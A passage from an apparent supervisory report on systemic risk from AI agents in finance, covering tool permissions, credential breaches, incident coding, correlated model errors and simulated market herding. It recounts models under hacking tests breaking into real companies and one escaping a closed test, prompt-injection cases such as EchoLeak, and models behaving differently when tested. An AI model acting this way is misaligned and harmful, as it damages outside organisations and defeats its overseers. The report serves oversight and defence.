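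Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and each server is a small program that offers one or more tools. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that help an agent reason and those that change something. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

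Stein estimated use from monthly download counts in two large software registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers. Each download counted as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, 90% of its recorded use counts as action, even if the agent that installed it only reads files. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers try out, not what organisations use routinely. The counts also leave out many connectors that users add directly to chatbots, and tools on remote servers that nobody needs to download.

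The 27% starting point is also weak because it rests on very little use. MCP was new in November 2024, and monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Action tools made up only 36% of published tools, and much of the growth in downloads of action tools came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a computer. What a tool can change depends on the accounts it logs in to, which download counts don't show. A payment tool might have credentials for an empty test account or for an insurer's main bank account.

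The study is more useful as an early warning. It found 47 public servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. A supervisor could use that rise to decide what to ask firms, and Stein's team has worked with the Bank of England on this kind of monitoring. However, software development and IT accounted for 90% of server downloads, while business management, finance and customer service together accounted for 5%, so the overall shift to action tools is weak evidence about insurers.

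Public files occasionally show which permissions people have actually given AI agents. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of a settings file in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores the commands a developer has permanently approved. Some copies included working passwords and keys. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, and Apiiro could identify only 63 affected organisations.

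### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is usually to narrow what each credential can do. If 24 of the 30 insurers need the connector only to read their payment systems, removing its write access to those systems would cut the number of systems its supplier can change from 60 to 36. Each insurer would have to test its agent afterwards, since a missing permission could interrupt the agent's work. Some services offer only broad permissions, so an insurer can't always grant only what its agent needs.

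Firms and suppliers should also delete credentials and systems they no longer use. Klue's attackers got in through an abandoned credential. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* covers an October 2026 breach at OpenCode, which makes software for coding agents. The intruder reached a system that OpenCode was retiring, where teams had stored their keys for several companies' models.

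Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in last week's logs. A short lifetime gives much less protection if the thief also has the refresh token, as in the Drift case, or can keep taking new tokens from the supplier. Short lifetimes also make agents depend more on the identity service that renews their tokens. A morning's outage of that service would stop nearly all agents if tokens last an hour, while most could keep working if tokens last a week. DFSA warns that firms with different direct suppliers may rely on the same identity services, so such an outage could affect a whole sector.

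When a supplier has lost control of its tokens, its customers need to revoke them quickly and together, which can be disruptive. Composio (2026) deleted every API key that customers had created before a cut-off on 22 May, and they had to create new ones to restore service. Mintlify, one of those customers, disabled the affected features of its product and tried to revoke its own customers' credentials too. Hatz AI had to tell its partners how to reconnect their workflows and agents. Material Security reports that where connections used API keys from other services, Composio could not revoke those keys, and only end users could do so by going to those services directly.

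In the OpenCode case, a security firm advised users to list every exposed key, create replacements, switch all their systems over, and then check that the old keys no longer worked. Creating replacements before revoking the old keys avoids an interruption but gives a thief more time to use them. An insurer should probably accept the interruption and immediately revoke any exposed credential that can move money.

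DFSA also notes that defensive steps that each protect one institution can together cause wider disruption. If 30 insurers disconnect the same connector on one morning, 30 claims agents stop. A sector could prepare by agreeing who will send the warning, which credentials to revoke first and how firms will work without the connector. It should then rehearse the plan, because a rehearsal may show many firms that they don't know where they have used a key.

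Changes at the supplier can help all its customers at once. Composio says that since the breach it has let customers manage their own encryption keys and restrict which network addresses can use a credential. It has also introduced a product that gives every agent on a team access to the company's apps through one shared connection. That leaves fewer credentials to manage, but each one gives wider access, and investigators may find it harder to tell which agent used it.

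### Signs of a misleading map

A permission map is probably incomplete if it lists only suppliers with contracts. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) describes an attack on Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. A Vercel employee had connected a work Google account to a small AI tool made by Context.ai. An attacker who had stolen tokens from Context.ai took over the employee's account and reached some of Vercel's internal systems. Context.ai said Vercel was not its customer. An organisation can look for missing suppliers by comparing its map with the list of authorised apps in its Google, Microsoft or Salesforce administrator settings.

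It is another warning if all 30 insurers report the same rights for the connector, because they may have copied the supplier's standard description instead of checking their own settings. The supervisor can ask a few of them to export their settings and compare these with what they reported. It should also ask the supplier how many insurers it serves. If the supplier says 34 and the map has 30, four insurers have either forgotten to report the connector or reached it through another vendor.

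The map can overstate reach if two insurers in the same group list one payment system under different names, or if it still includes tokens that firms have revoked. It can also understate reach, even when every entry is correct. The Drift thief searched the exported data for passwords and keys that customers had left in their records and that opened other services. No grant to Drift covered those services, so a map built from grants would omit them. Until firms have searched their own records for stored passwords and keys, a supervisor should treat a connector's measured reach as a minimum.

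## Finding failures that recur across organisations

Dependency and permission maps show which failures a sector's organisations could share, but a supervisor has to compare incident reports to find failures that have already happened at more than one of them.

To find failures that recur across organisations, whoever monitors the sector first defines which events organisations should report and collects the same minimum record of each one. They then code every report by symptom and root cause, and look for a component that the affected deployments share. If they find one, they test whether it caused the failures and warn the other organisations that use it.

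### Incidents and near misses

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has directly or indirectly harmed people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "hazard" for something that could plausibly lead to an incident.

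A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because it was stopped or by chance. The claims agent's payment permission is a hazard, because it could lead to a wrong payment, but nothing has happened yet. In August, the agent misread the dates on 31 claims and a handler noticed before paying them, which was a near miss. If the insurer had underpaid the 31 customers, it would have been an incident.

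Near misses are useful because they usually outnumber harmful incidents, so a pattern can appear before anyone is harmed. They are harder to define, since agents make small mistakes all day and staff correct them. A supervisor that asked firms to report every correction would receive more reports than it could review. It could ask for a report only when an agent acted or tried to act beyond its authority, or when the harm would have exceeded a set amount if nobody had stepped in. Hazards such as unused permissions can stay in the inventory.

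### What an investigator needs to know

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task, an unavailable tool or a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking an input or choosing a bad action. The term "cognitive" doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

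One incident can have causes of all three kinds, and different people can fix different causes. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, the developer can improve the agent's filters and the organisation using the agent can block the page.

To find out which causes apply, investigators need activity logs and information about the system and its tools. Much of this is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what should go into the report from what developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

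| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts, with private details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, including reasoning, times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version; links to public documentation; settings that aren't sensitive | Records of training, design and changes; secure access for re-running the incident |
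| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do and what access it requires | The agent's requests and the replies; how it got access; the tool's state before and after; errors |

The exact versions are the most valuable part of the report for a sector-wide view, because a supervisor can match them with other organisations' records. To help judge whether a pattern is real, the supervisor should also ask how the organisation discovered the problem and how often the agent had done the same job without the problem occurring.

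Logs are useful only if they still exist when somebody decides to check them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported an incident.

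Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. The public advisories describe the attack but don't explain why Copilot followed the hidden instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and followed them anyway. Without knowing which, an organisation that has only the public information can't easily tell whether its own agent has the same weakness.

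### Coding symptoms and causes

Two insurers may describe the same failure differently, so reports need common codes. A symptom code records what people saw, and a root-cause code records why it happened. The supervisor needs both because one cause can produce several symptoms, and different causes can produce the same symptom. For the misread dates, an insurer would know the symptom at once but might not learn the cause for weeks, so it should be able to enter "unknown" as the root cause until then.

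Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) offer a possible starting point in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. They collected 13,602 bug reports and code fixes from 40 popular open-source projects for building or running agents, and drew a random sample of 385 that kept the mix of project types. Two of the researchers labelled each fault in the sample, then grouped the labels into 34 fault types in four broad classes.

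| Class | Faults | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Wrong model settings; an agent that doesn't stop |
| Context and memory | 67 | Data in an unexpected format; faulty timestamps in saved records |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | Badly formed requests; missing credentials |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Incompatible software versions; hidden error messages |

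The most common root cause, with 101 faults, was a data mismatch, in which one component produced data in a form that the next didn't expect. Dependency drift came second with 79 faults, or 21.9%. This happens when outside software changes and the agent's own code no longer works with it. (The counts are slightly incomplete. The four classes add up to 370 faults and the root causes to 361, which is the total behind the percentage.)

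Dependency drift matters across a sector because one change to a widely used library can break many agents at once. Changes to model providers' interfaces caused similar trouble. One update to OpenAI's client software removed support for a timeout setting, and requests from AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents, began to fail. Dependency drift, unstable model interfaces and unstable outside services together account for 37% of the faults with a recorded cause.

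These proportions probably won't hold among insurers, because only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications, while 234 came from frameworks. At least 44 of the 79 dependency-drift faults appeared as installation or build errors, so developers probably noticed most of them before the agent did any work. A change that leaves an agent running but alters its answers is more dangerous, and developers are less likely to file a bug report about it.

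Symptoms were also a poor guide to causes in the cases customers would be most likely to notice, where an agent behaved oddly, such as by repeating steps or ignoring its role. Only half of these 24 cases came from the most common cause, trouble keeping track of the agent's state. By contrast, 26 of the 28 installation errors came from dependency drift.

Shah and colleagues excluded problems that nobody could reproduce. That makes sense for a study of bugs, but a supervisor should keep reports of such problems, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. A failure that one insurer can't reproduce may still match failures at five others.

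People also need practice before they apply codes consistently. When two annotators judged which projects counted as agentic, their agreement was 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria. Forty insurers coding their own incidents would probably start with even less agreement, so a small central team should recode a sample.

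### Testing a suspected component

Suppose insurers report 12 similar incidents in three months, and ten of them involve component C, which 40% of the insurers use. If C were irrelevant, about five of the 12 would involve it. The probability that ten or more would do so by chance is

P = (66 × 0.4¹⁰ × 0.6²) + (12 × 0.4¹¹ × 0.6) + 0.4¹² ≈ 0.003

The terms are the probabilities that exactly ten, eleven and twelve of the 12 incidents involve C. There are 66 ways to choose which ten do, and 12 ways to choose which eleven do.

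This unlikely result is weaker evidence against C than it seems, because the supervisor probably didn't start by suspecting C. If it checked 50 components and picked the one that stood out, it had 50 chances to find a coincidence. Even if all 50 were harmless, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one would appear in ten or more incidents, assuming that 40% of insurers use each component and that they choose components independently.

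The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With a 5% risk and 50 tests, the threshold for each component is 0.001. C's result of 0.003 is above that threshold, though 11 incidents out of 12 would have met it. The supervisor therefore has reason to investigate C but does not have proof.

The supervisor can test the lead by waiting for new incidents and checking C alone. The ordinary 5% threshold then applies, and it would be met if nine of the next 12 incidents involved C. If an experiment could give the answer sooner, it would be better than waiting for 12 more failures. An insurer could run the same 50 old claims through its agent with C and with a substitute, repeating each run several times because the answers vary. If C was updated recently, the supervisor can also check whether failures began at each insurer after it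 installed the update.

An experiment also helps when components are always used together. If every insurer that uses C also uses Model A, the incident reports can't show which one caused the failures. The supervisor would need an insurer that uses only one of them, or a test that changes one at a time.

A supervisor can issue a warning before a fault is proven. If 16 insurers use C and each needs a day to check it, a false alarm takes up 16 working days, which may cost far less than another month of wrong payments. The supervisor should describe the symptom, the version involved and how to check for the fault, and say how confident it is. Otherwise, insurers might all disconnect C at the same time.

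### Missing denominators and uneven reporting

The calculation assumes that an incident is equally likely at every insurer, so that C's expected share of incidents equals its share of firms. That is wrong if C's users are larger than other insurers. Suppose they handle 70% of the claims that agents process. Even if C were harmless, there would then be about a one in four chance that ten or more of the 12 incidents involved it. The right denominator is the number of claims, but most incident reports don't include it.

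The test also assumes that the 12 incidents are independent. If eight of them happened at one insurer on one afternoon, those eight are closer to a single piece of evidence.

Uneven reporting can create a pattern from nothing. Suppose C's supplier has added a button for reporting errors, so its users report 60% of their incidents, while other insurers report 10%. If C is harmless and has 40% of the incidents, it will still appear in 80% of the reports:

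(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8

Ten out of 12 would be an ordinary result, and the supervisor would be about to punish the supplier that had made reporting easiest. Publicity can skew the reports in the same way, because a warning about C prompts its users to look for failures that other insurers overlook. A supervisor can check for this by asking a few randomly chosen insurers, including some that don't use C, to search their logs for the same symptom.

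### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The incidents looked similar, but only some involved the same contractor, a testing firm called Irregular.

| Developer of the model | Whose test environment | When it happened | When found | When public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
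| Anthropic (three incidents) | Irregular | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Meta | Irregular | Not disclosed | Unclear | 5 August |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | By 7 August |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic (UK government test) | UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | Unclear | 4 August |

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machines to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open without Anthropic or Irregular knowing.

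In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and obtained credentials and access to a database. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

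In the next case, a configuration error during a test run by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) adds an OpenAI case and quotes Irregular's spokesperson calling the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Ofonagoro's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) also links all three companies to one contractor.

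The OpenAI case in this group is almost certainly not the Hugging Face attack, in which the models escaped a closed test by exploiting an unknown software flaw. The UK test doesn't belong in the group either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions.

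A supervisor that classified these cases only by symptom would group them all together, because in each one a model under test attacked real systems. Classifying by root cause would separate Irregular's open connections from the flaw in OpenAI's environment and the access the UK institute had deliberately granted. Classifying by symptom would still have been useful in July, before anyone knew the causes.

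We can't use the statistical test on Irregular because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs it reviewed took place in Irregular's environments. All three incidents would involve Irregular by chance 73% of the time if it hosted 90% of the runs, but only 0.1% of the time if it hosted 10%. The evidence against its set-up comes instead from how the incidents happened. Irregular's own post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, confirms that it had unintentionally made internet access available in some tests.

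Sources differ even on the number of incidents. Anthropic counts three incidents in six runs. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* counts two events for Anthropic, perhaps because it treats everything the company disclosed in July as one event. It also lists one escape by a Google model and reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

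Irregular hasn't given a total for its own tests, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). A computer scientist quoted in the article accused Irregular of making several break-ins sound like one. A report form can avoid this dispute by recording the runs, the organisations harmed and the underlying fault separately. Anthropic's entry would then show six runs, three organisations and one fault.

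### Whether an earlier warning would have helped

Between April and late July there was nothing to share, because Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed the attacks, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach. The six runs made up about one in every 23,500 runs, so an auditor who checked one run in a thousand would have had only a 0.6% chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped expose the problem sooner.

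If someone had noticed in April and told Irregular, it could have closed the connection for all its clients. That would probably have prevented any later incidents at Anthropic. It might also have prevented those at Meta and OpenAI, but we don't know when their tests took place.

The July disclosures show more clearly that sharing helps to find failures. Anthropic began its review on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face two days earlier. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. OpenAI's case had a different cause, but Anthropic knew what to look for because OpenAI had described what its models did. A warning that named only the software flaw might have led Anthropic to check for that flaw, find nothing and stop.

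Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. A quick warning from Irregular could have prevented the attack if Meta's test had not yet happened, but otherwise could only have helped Meta find it sooner. Martin reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients. So a laboratory that used Irregular and had heard nothing would have had to search its own logs to find out whether it was affected.

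More cases may remain undiscovered. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) quotes Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, who points out that Anthropic found the attacks only because it looked for them and that nobody knows how common such attacks are. The public list of cases therefore depends partly on which laboratories searched.

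### Where reports go now

Public incident databases cover only incidents that are already public, and Ezell and colleagues found that the entries lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools. Incidents with different causes can also look alike in public reports. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database might record both as collisions with similar injuries and a similar technical cause.

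The AI-generated summary in the OECD monitor's entry on the Claude incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes them to misconfigured test environments but doesn't mention Irregular. Someone searching such summaries for a common contractor would miss the connection.

Developers have much better data on their own systems. When a user reports a problem to OpenAI, for instance, staff can use the conversation's identifier to find the full logs. But when a developer keeps its analysis to itself, other organisations can't check it.

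The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, these reports would include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, though Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not yet explained how to do that analysis. Financial firms covered by the EU's resilience rules must already report serious technology incidents, whether or not an agent was involved.

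In her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* on 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called near-miss reporting for agentic AI a regulatory priority. Legal 500 reports that the FCA's existing rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* also says that firms' incident reporting must cover them.

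It is unclear how much this changes. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* notes that the FCA's guidance of the same day only applies existing rules to AI, so the FCA appears to be explaining how it interprets duties that firms already have. Firms will still need to know what makes a near miss "significant". Without a common threshold, one insurer might report the 31 misread claims while another treats the same event as routine quality control, and comparing the two would mostly show differences in their reporting habits.

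Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced on 12 October that amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Because the bill concerns essential services, reporting could extend to energy companies and hospitals, which the FCA doesn't supervise.

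In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, says the announcement contained no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She warns that the reporting duty is only under consideration, and might apply to the operators of essential services that suffer an attack instead of the AI companies. The Claude incidents support her concern, because at least two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything and so would have had nothing to report. Reports from victims also couldn't have explained the incidents, because only Anthropic and Irregular had the records needed to do so.

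### What made pilots report

Aviation faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots.

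In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to use it, because they would be confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting and analysing the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way.

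Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. Its air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before a 2001 law protected them from punishment and kept their reports confidential. The next year they filed about 980, according to their employer, Naviair. Publicity about the law may explain some of the rise, and many of the extra reports probably concerned minor events. Still, a rise that large is hard to explain unless fear of punishment had been keeping controllers from reporting.

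A pilot who reports a mistake is personally protected, but reports about AI agents usually come from companies, which may worry more about lawsuits and losing customers than about a regulator's fine. If the FCA promised not to punish insurers for near misses they report promptly, that would remove only part of the worry. Protecting individual employees could also help, since the claims handler who spots the misread dates may know about the problem long before the company decides whether to report it.

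An agent's log can make reporting easier because investigators don't have to rely on someone's memory of the incident. But the log may contain customers' data, which most pilots' accounts of incidents do not.

Confidential reports also have to keep the details needed to find a common cause. Removing an insurer's name does little harm, but removing the model version or the connector's name would make finding one impossible. Even a large number of reports can't by themselves show how common a failure is, because people choose whether to report. NASA gives the same caution about its own database.

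## Testing whether different organisations' agents fail alike

Incident reports can reveal a common failure only after it has happened at several organisations. A supervisor can look for common failures earlier by giving different organisations' agents the same cases and comparing their mistakes.

Counting how many organisations use each supplier can't replace testing whether their agents fail alike. Two insurers' agents may run on models from different companies and still misread the same unusual claim, perhaps because both developers used similar training data. Two agents on the same model may make different mistakes because one looks up each policy in a database while the other relies on what the customer wrote. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium noted in February that failures can be correlated between firms even if the underlying models differ. They attributed this to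 a combination of speed, autonomy and shared dependencies that give attackers the same way in.

### Correlated error

Two agents have correlated errors if one is more likely to be wrong on the cases that the other gets wrong. The chance that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

Suppose two insurers' agents are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the second agent is wrong in 5% of the cases where the first is, so both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If the second is wrong in half the cases where the first is, both fail in 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of cases, ten times as many. Each agent's error rate is 5% either way, so neither insurer could tell from its own records whether the errors were independent.

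Correlation changes how errors bunch together, but not their total number. If forty agents are each wrong on 5% of test claims, an average of two will be wrong on each claim, however correlated their errors are. With independent errors, ten or more agents would be wrong on the same claim only about once in 48,000 claims. If the agents always failed together, all forty would be wrong on the same 5% of claims.

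Two agents can also give different wrong answers. If a claim is worth £2,000 and one agent proposes £1,500 while the other proposes £2,600, anyone who compares the proposals will see a problem. If both propose £1,500, comparing them won't reveal the error, and customers of both insurers will lose money on claims like this one.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, which rank models on standard tests.

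| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both were wrong | Agreement if models picked wrong answers at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict. On Helm, 97.5% of pairs did.

Sharing a developer explained only a small part of this, raising agreement by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and two on Helm, after allowing for other differences between the models. Sharing a basic architecture added about eight points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the only one with architecture data. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. So if every insurer switched to the best model from a different supplier,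 supplier shares would look much less concentrated, but the agents might still make many of the same mistakes.

The comparison can also reveal links missing from a dependency graph. One model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A supervisor that finds such a pair should ask the developers whether one model is based on the other.

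Random choice is a weak benchmark, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose one of them 75% of the time and the other two 12.5% of the time each. Two models choosing independently would then agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of their shared errors, almost exactly the Helm average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores these differences. The customer is harmed in the same way either way, but if the question itself draws models to the same wrong answer, replacing one insurer's model won't help much.

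The percentages in the table also don't show how often both models are wrong, so a supervisor needs that figure as well. Two excellent models that share only three errors in 10,000 questions could score 100%, while two poor models that often fail together could score 30%.

The study tested models answering questions, not agents using tools. An agent can look up a fact that its model doesn't know, but it can also fail in ways that a multiple-choice test can't detect, such as sending the right payment twice. An earlier study by Toups and colleagues (2023) examined deployed machine-learning systems and found homogeneous outcomes, but it predates the agents that insurers use now.

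Agents that run on the same model may not be very independent, even if their instructions differ. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that one model's code varied less than the code it was trained on, and that changing the prompt or the model's settings didn't fix this. That result concerns variety within one model's output, so it is only weak evidence about the agents of two insurers with different databases and tools.

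### When using different models helps

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by having twenty models score 1,800 pairings of real job descriptions and résumés. In one version, every firm had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest.

If the firms' preferences were random and independent, an applicant would have about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of getting no interview at any of the 20 firms. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same 25% of applicants and reject the other 75%. When the firms used different models, about 20% of applicants still got no interview anywhere. Using different models therefore removed most of the overlap, but far more remained than if the firms had decided independently.

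Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case the models were right to agree. Separating good judgement from shared error requires knowing the correct answers, so Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairings by hand and compared the models with those ratings. But if the human rater was too harsh on one résumé, every model that judged it fairly would appear to make the same error.

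When the simulation limited each firm to one hire, firms did best at hiring the strongest applicants if they used the latest models from several companies, and worst if they all used the same randomly chosen model. The latest models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. An insurer shouldn't adopt a worse model just to be different, and a supervisor that wants more independence should look for it among models of similar quality.

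### Comparing agents on the same cases

A supervisor could test the agents themselves by writing 1,000 realistic claims with agreed correct answers. Each of the forty insurers would run them through a copy of its own agent, with its usual instructions and tools but no access to real payments. The supervisor could then compare all 780 pairs of agents. For one pair, the results might be:

| Result | Claims |
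| --- | --- |
| Both right | 925 |
| Only the first agent wrong | 25 |
| Only the second agent wrong | 25 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 10 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 15 |

Each agent is wrong on 50 claims, or 5%. Both are wrong on 25 of the same claims. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on an average of 2.5. They give the same wrong answer on 15 of those 25, or 60%.

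On these figures, if an insurer used the second agent to review the first one's work, and a person looked at every disagreement, the check would expose 35 of the first agent's 50 errors. The other 15 would pass because the second agent made the same mistakes.

For the same reason, the supervisor shouldn't use a language model to mark the test. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others overstated the accuracy of those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given them too. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

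The supervisor also has to allow for some claims being harder than others. The claims agent described earlier was wrong on 10% of simple claims and 70% of complex ones, and 5% of its claims were complex. Two such agents with nothing in common would both fail on (0.95 × 0.1²) + (0.05 × 0.7²) = 3.4% of claims. Squaring their overall error rate of 13% gives only 1.7%, because it ignores the fact that complex claims are hard for every agent. The supervisor should therefore calculate the expected overlap separately for simple and complex claims.

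If an excess remains, the supervisor can look for its cause by having one insurer repeat the test, changing one shared component at a time. The supervisor would use the same method to check a component suspected from incident reports.

The supervisor would need to keep the test claims secret, because vendors might otherwise adjust their agents to pass. It would also need to repeat the test after important updates. It could start more cheaply with tests that vendors already run. Kim and colleagues point out that measuring correlation needs no new data if different models have already answered the same questions.

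### Simulated markets

A set of test claims can't reveal failures caused by agents changing each other's circumstances. In a financial market, for example, one agent's sale lowers the price that the next agent sees.

Suppose ten investment funds each use an agent that sells £1 billion of shares once the price has fallen by a set percentage, and each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. Bad news then cuts the price by 5%. If every agent is set to sell after a 5% fall, all ten sell and the price falls by 15% in total. If they are set to sell after falls of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, only the first one sells, and the fall stops at 6%.

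Herding means acting alike in a way that amplifies a price move. In her April letter to Parliament, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the Bank was working with international counterparts on simulations to find out when trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse. As part of this work, they could also explore whether agents' goals should take account of public policy.

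The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched one such simulation on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an agent-based model, in which many separate decision-makers respond to the same environment. Some of its portfolio managers follow fixed rules, while language models control the others. Researchers will compare how the two kinds interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time.

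The rule-based managers serve as a baseline for the language models. If both kinds sell together after bad news, the news or the market's design may be the cause. If only the language models do, the researchers can change one condition at a time to find out why. According to its BIS poster, the project also aims to study amplification under stress and test ways to change the agents' behaviour.

There are no findings yet. BIS lists the project as ongoing and plans to produce a working prototype and a report, including observations on how the AI behaves.

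Even if its results are clear, a simulation differs greatly from a real market. The designers decide how far each sale moves the price, and a small change in that assumption can turn a mild fall into a crash. Real markets also have people who buy when prices look low, lenders who demand their money back and authorities that intervene. A simulation of portfolio managers may reveal little about agents that make payments or trade within milliseconds. Models may also have learned about famous crashes during training, so they may respond differently to a scenario that resembles one than to a new scenario.

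There is evidence that some models behave differently in tests and in real use, a further difficulty that Breeden raised in a June speech covered in The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

A simulation can therefore show that herding is possible under certain conditions, but not how likely those conditions are. To judge that likelihood, a supervisor needs to know how many firms use trading agents and how much money the agents control. Few firms in the October survey had trading agents or expected to have them within a year, so the near-term danger from herding is probably small, although some of those firms could be very large.

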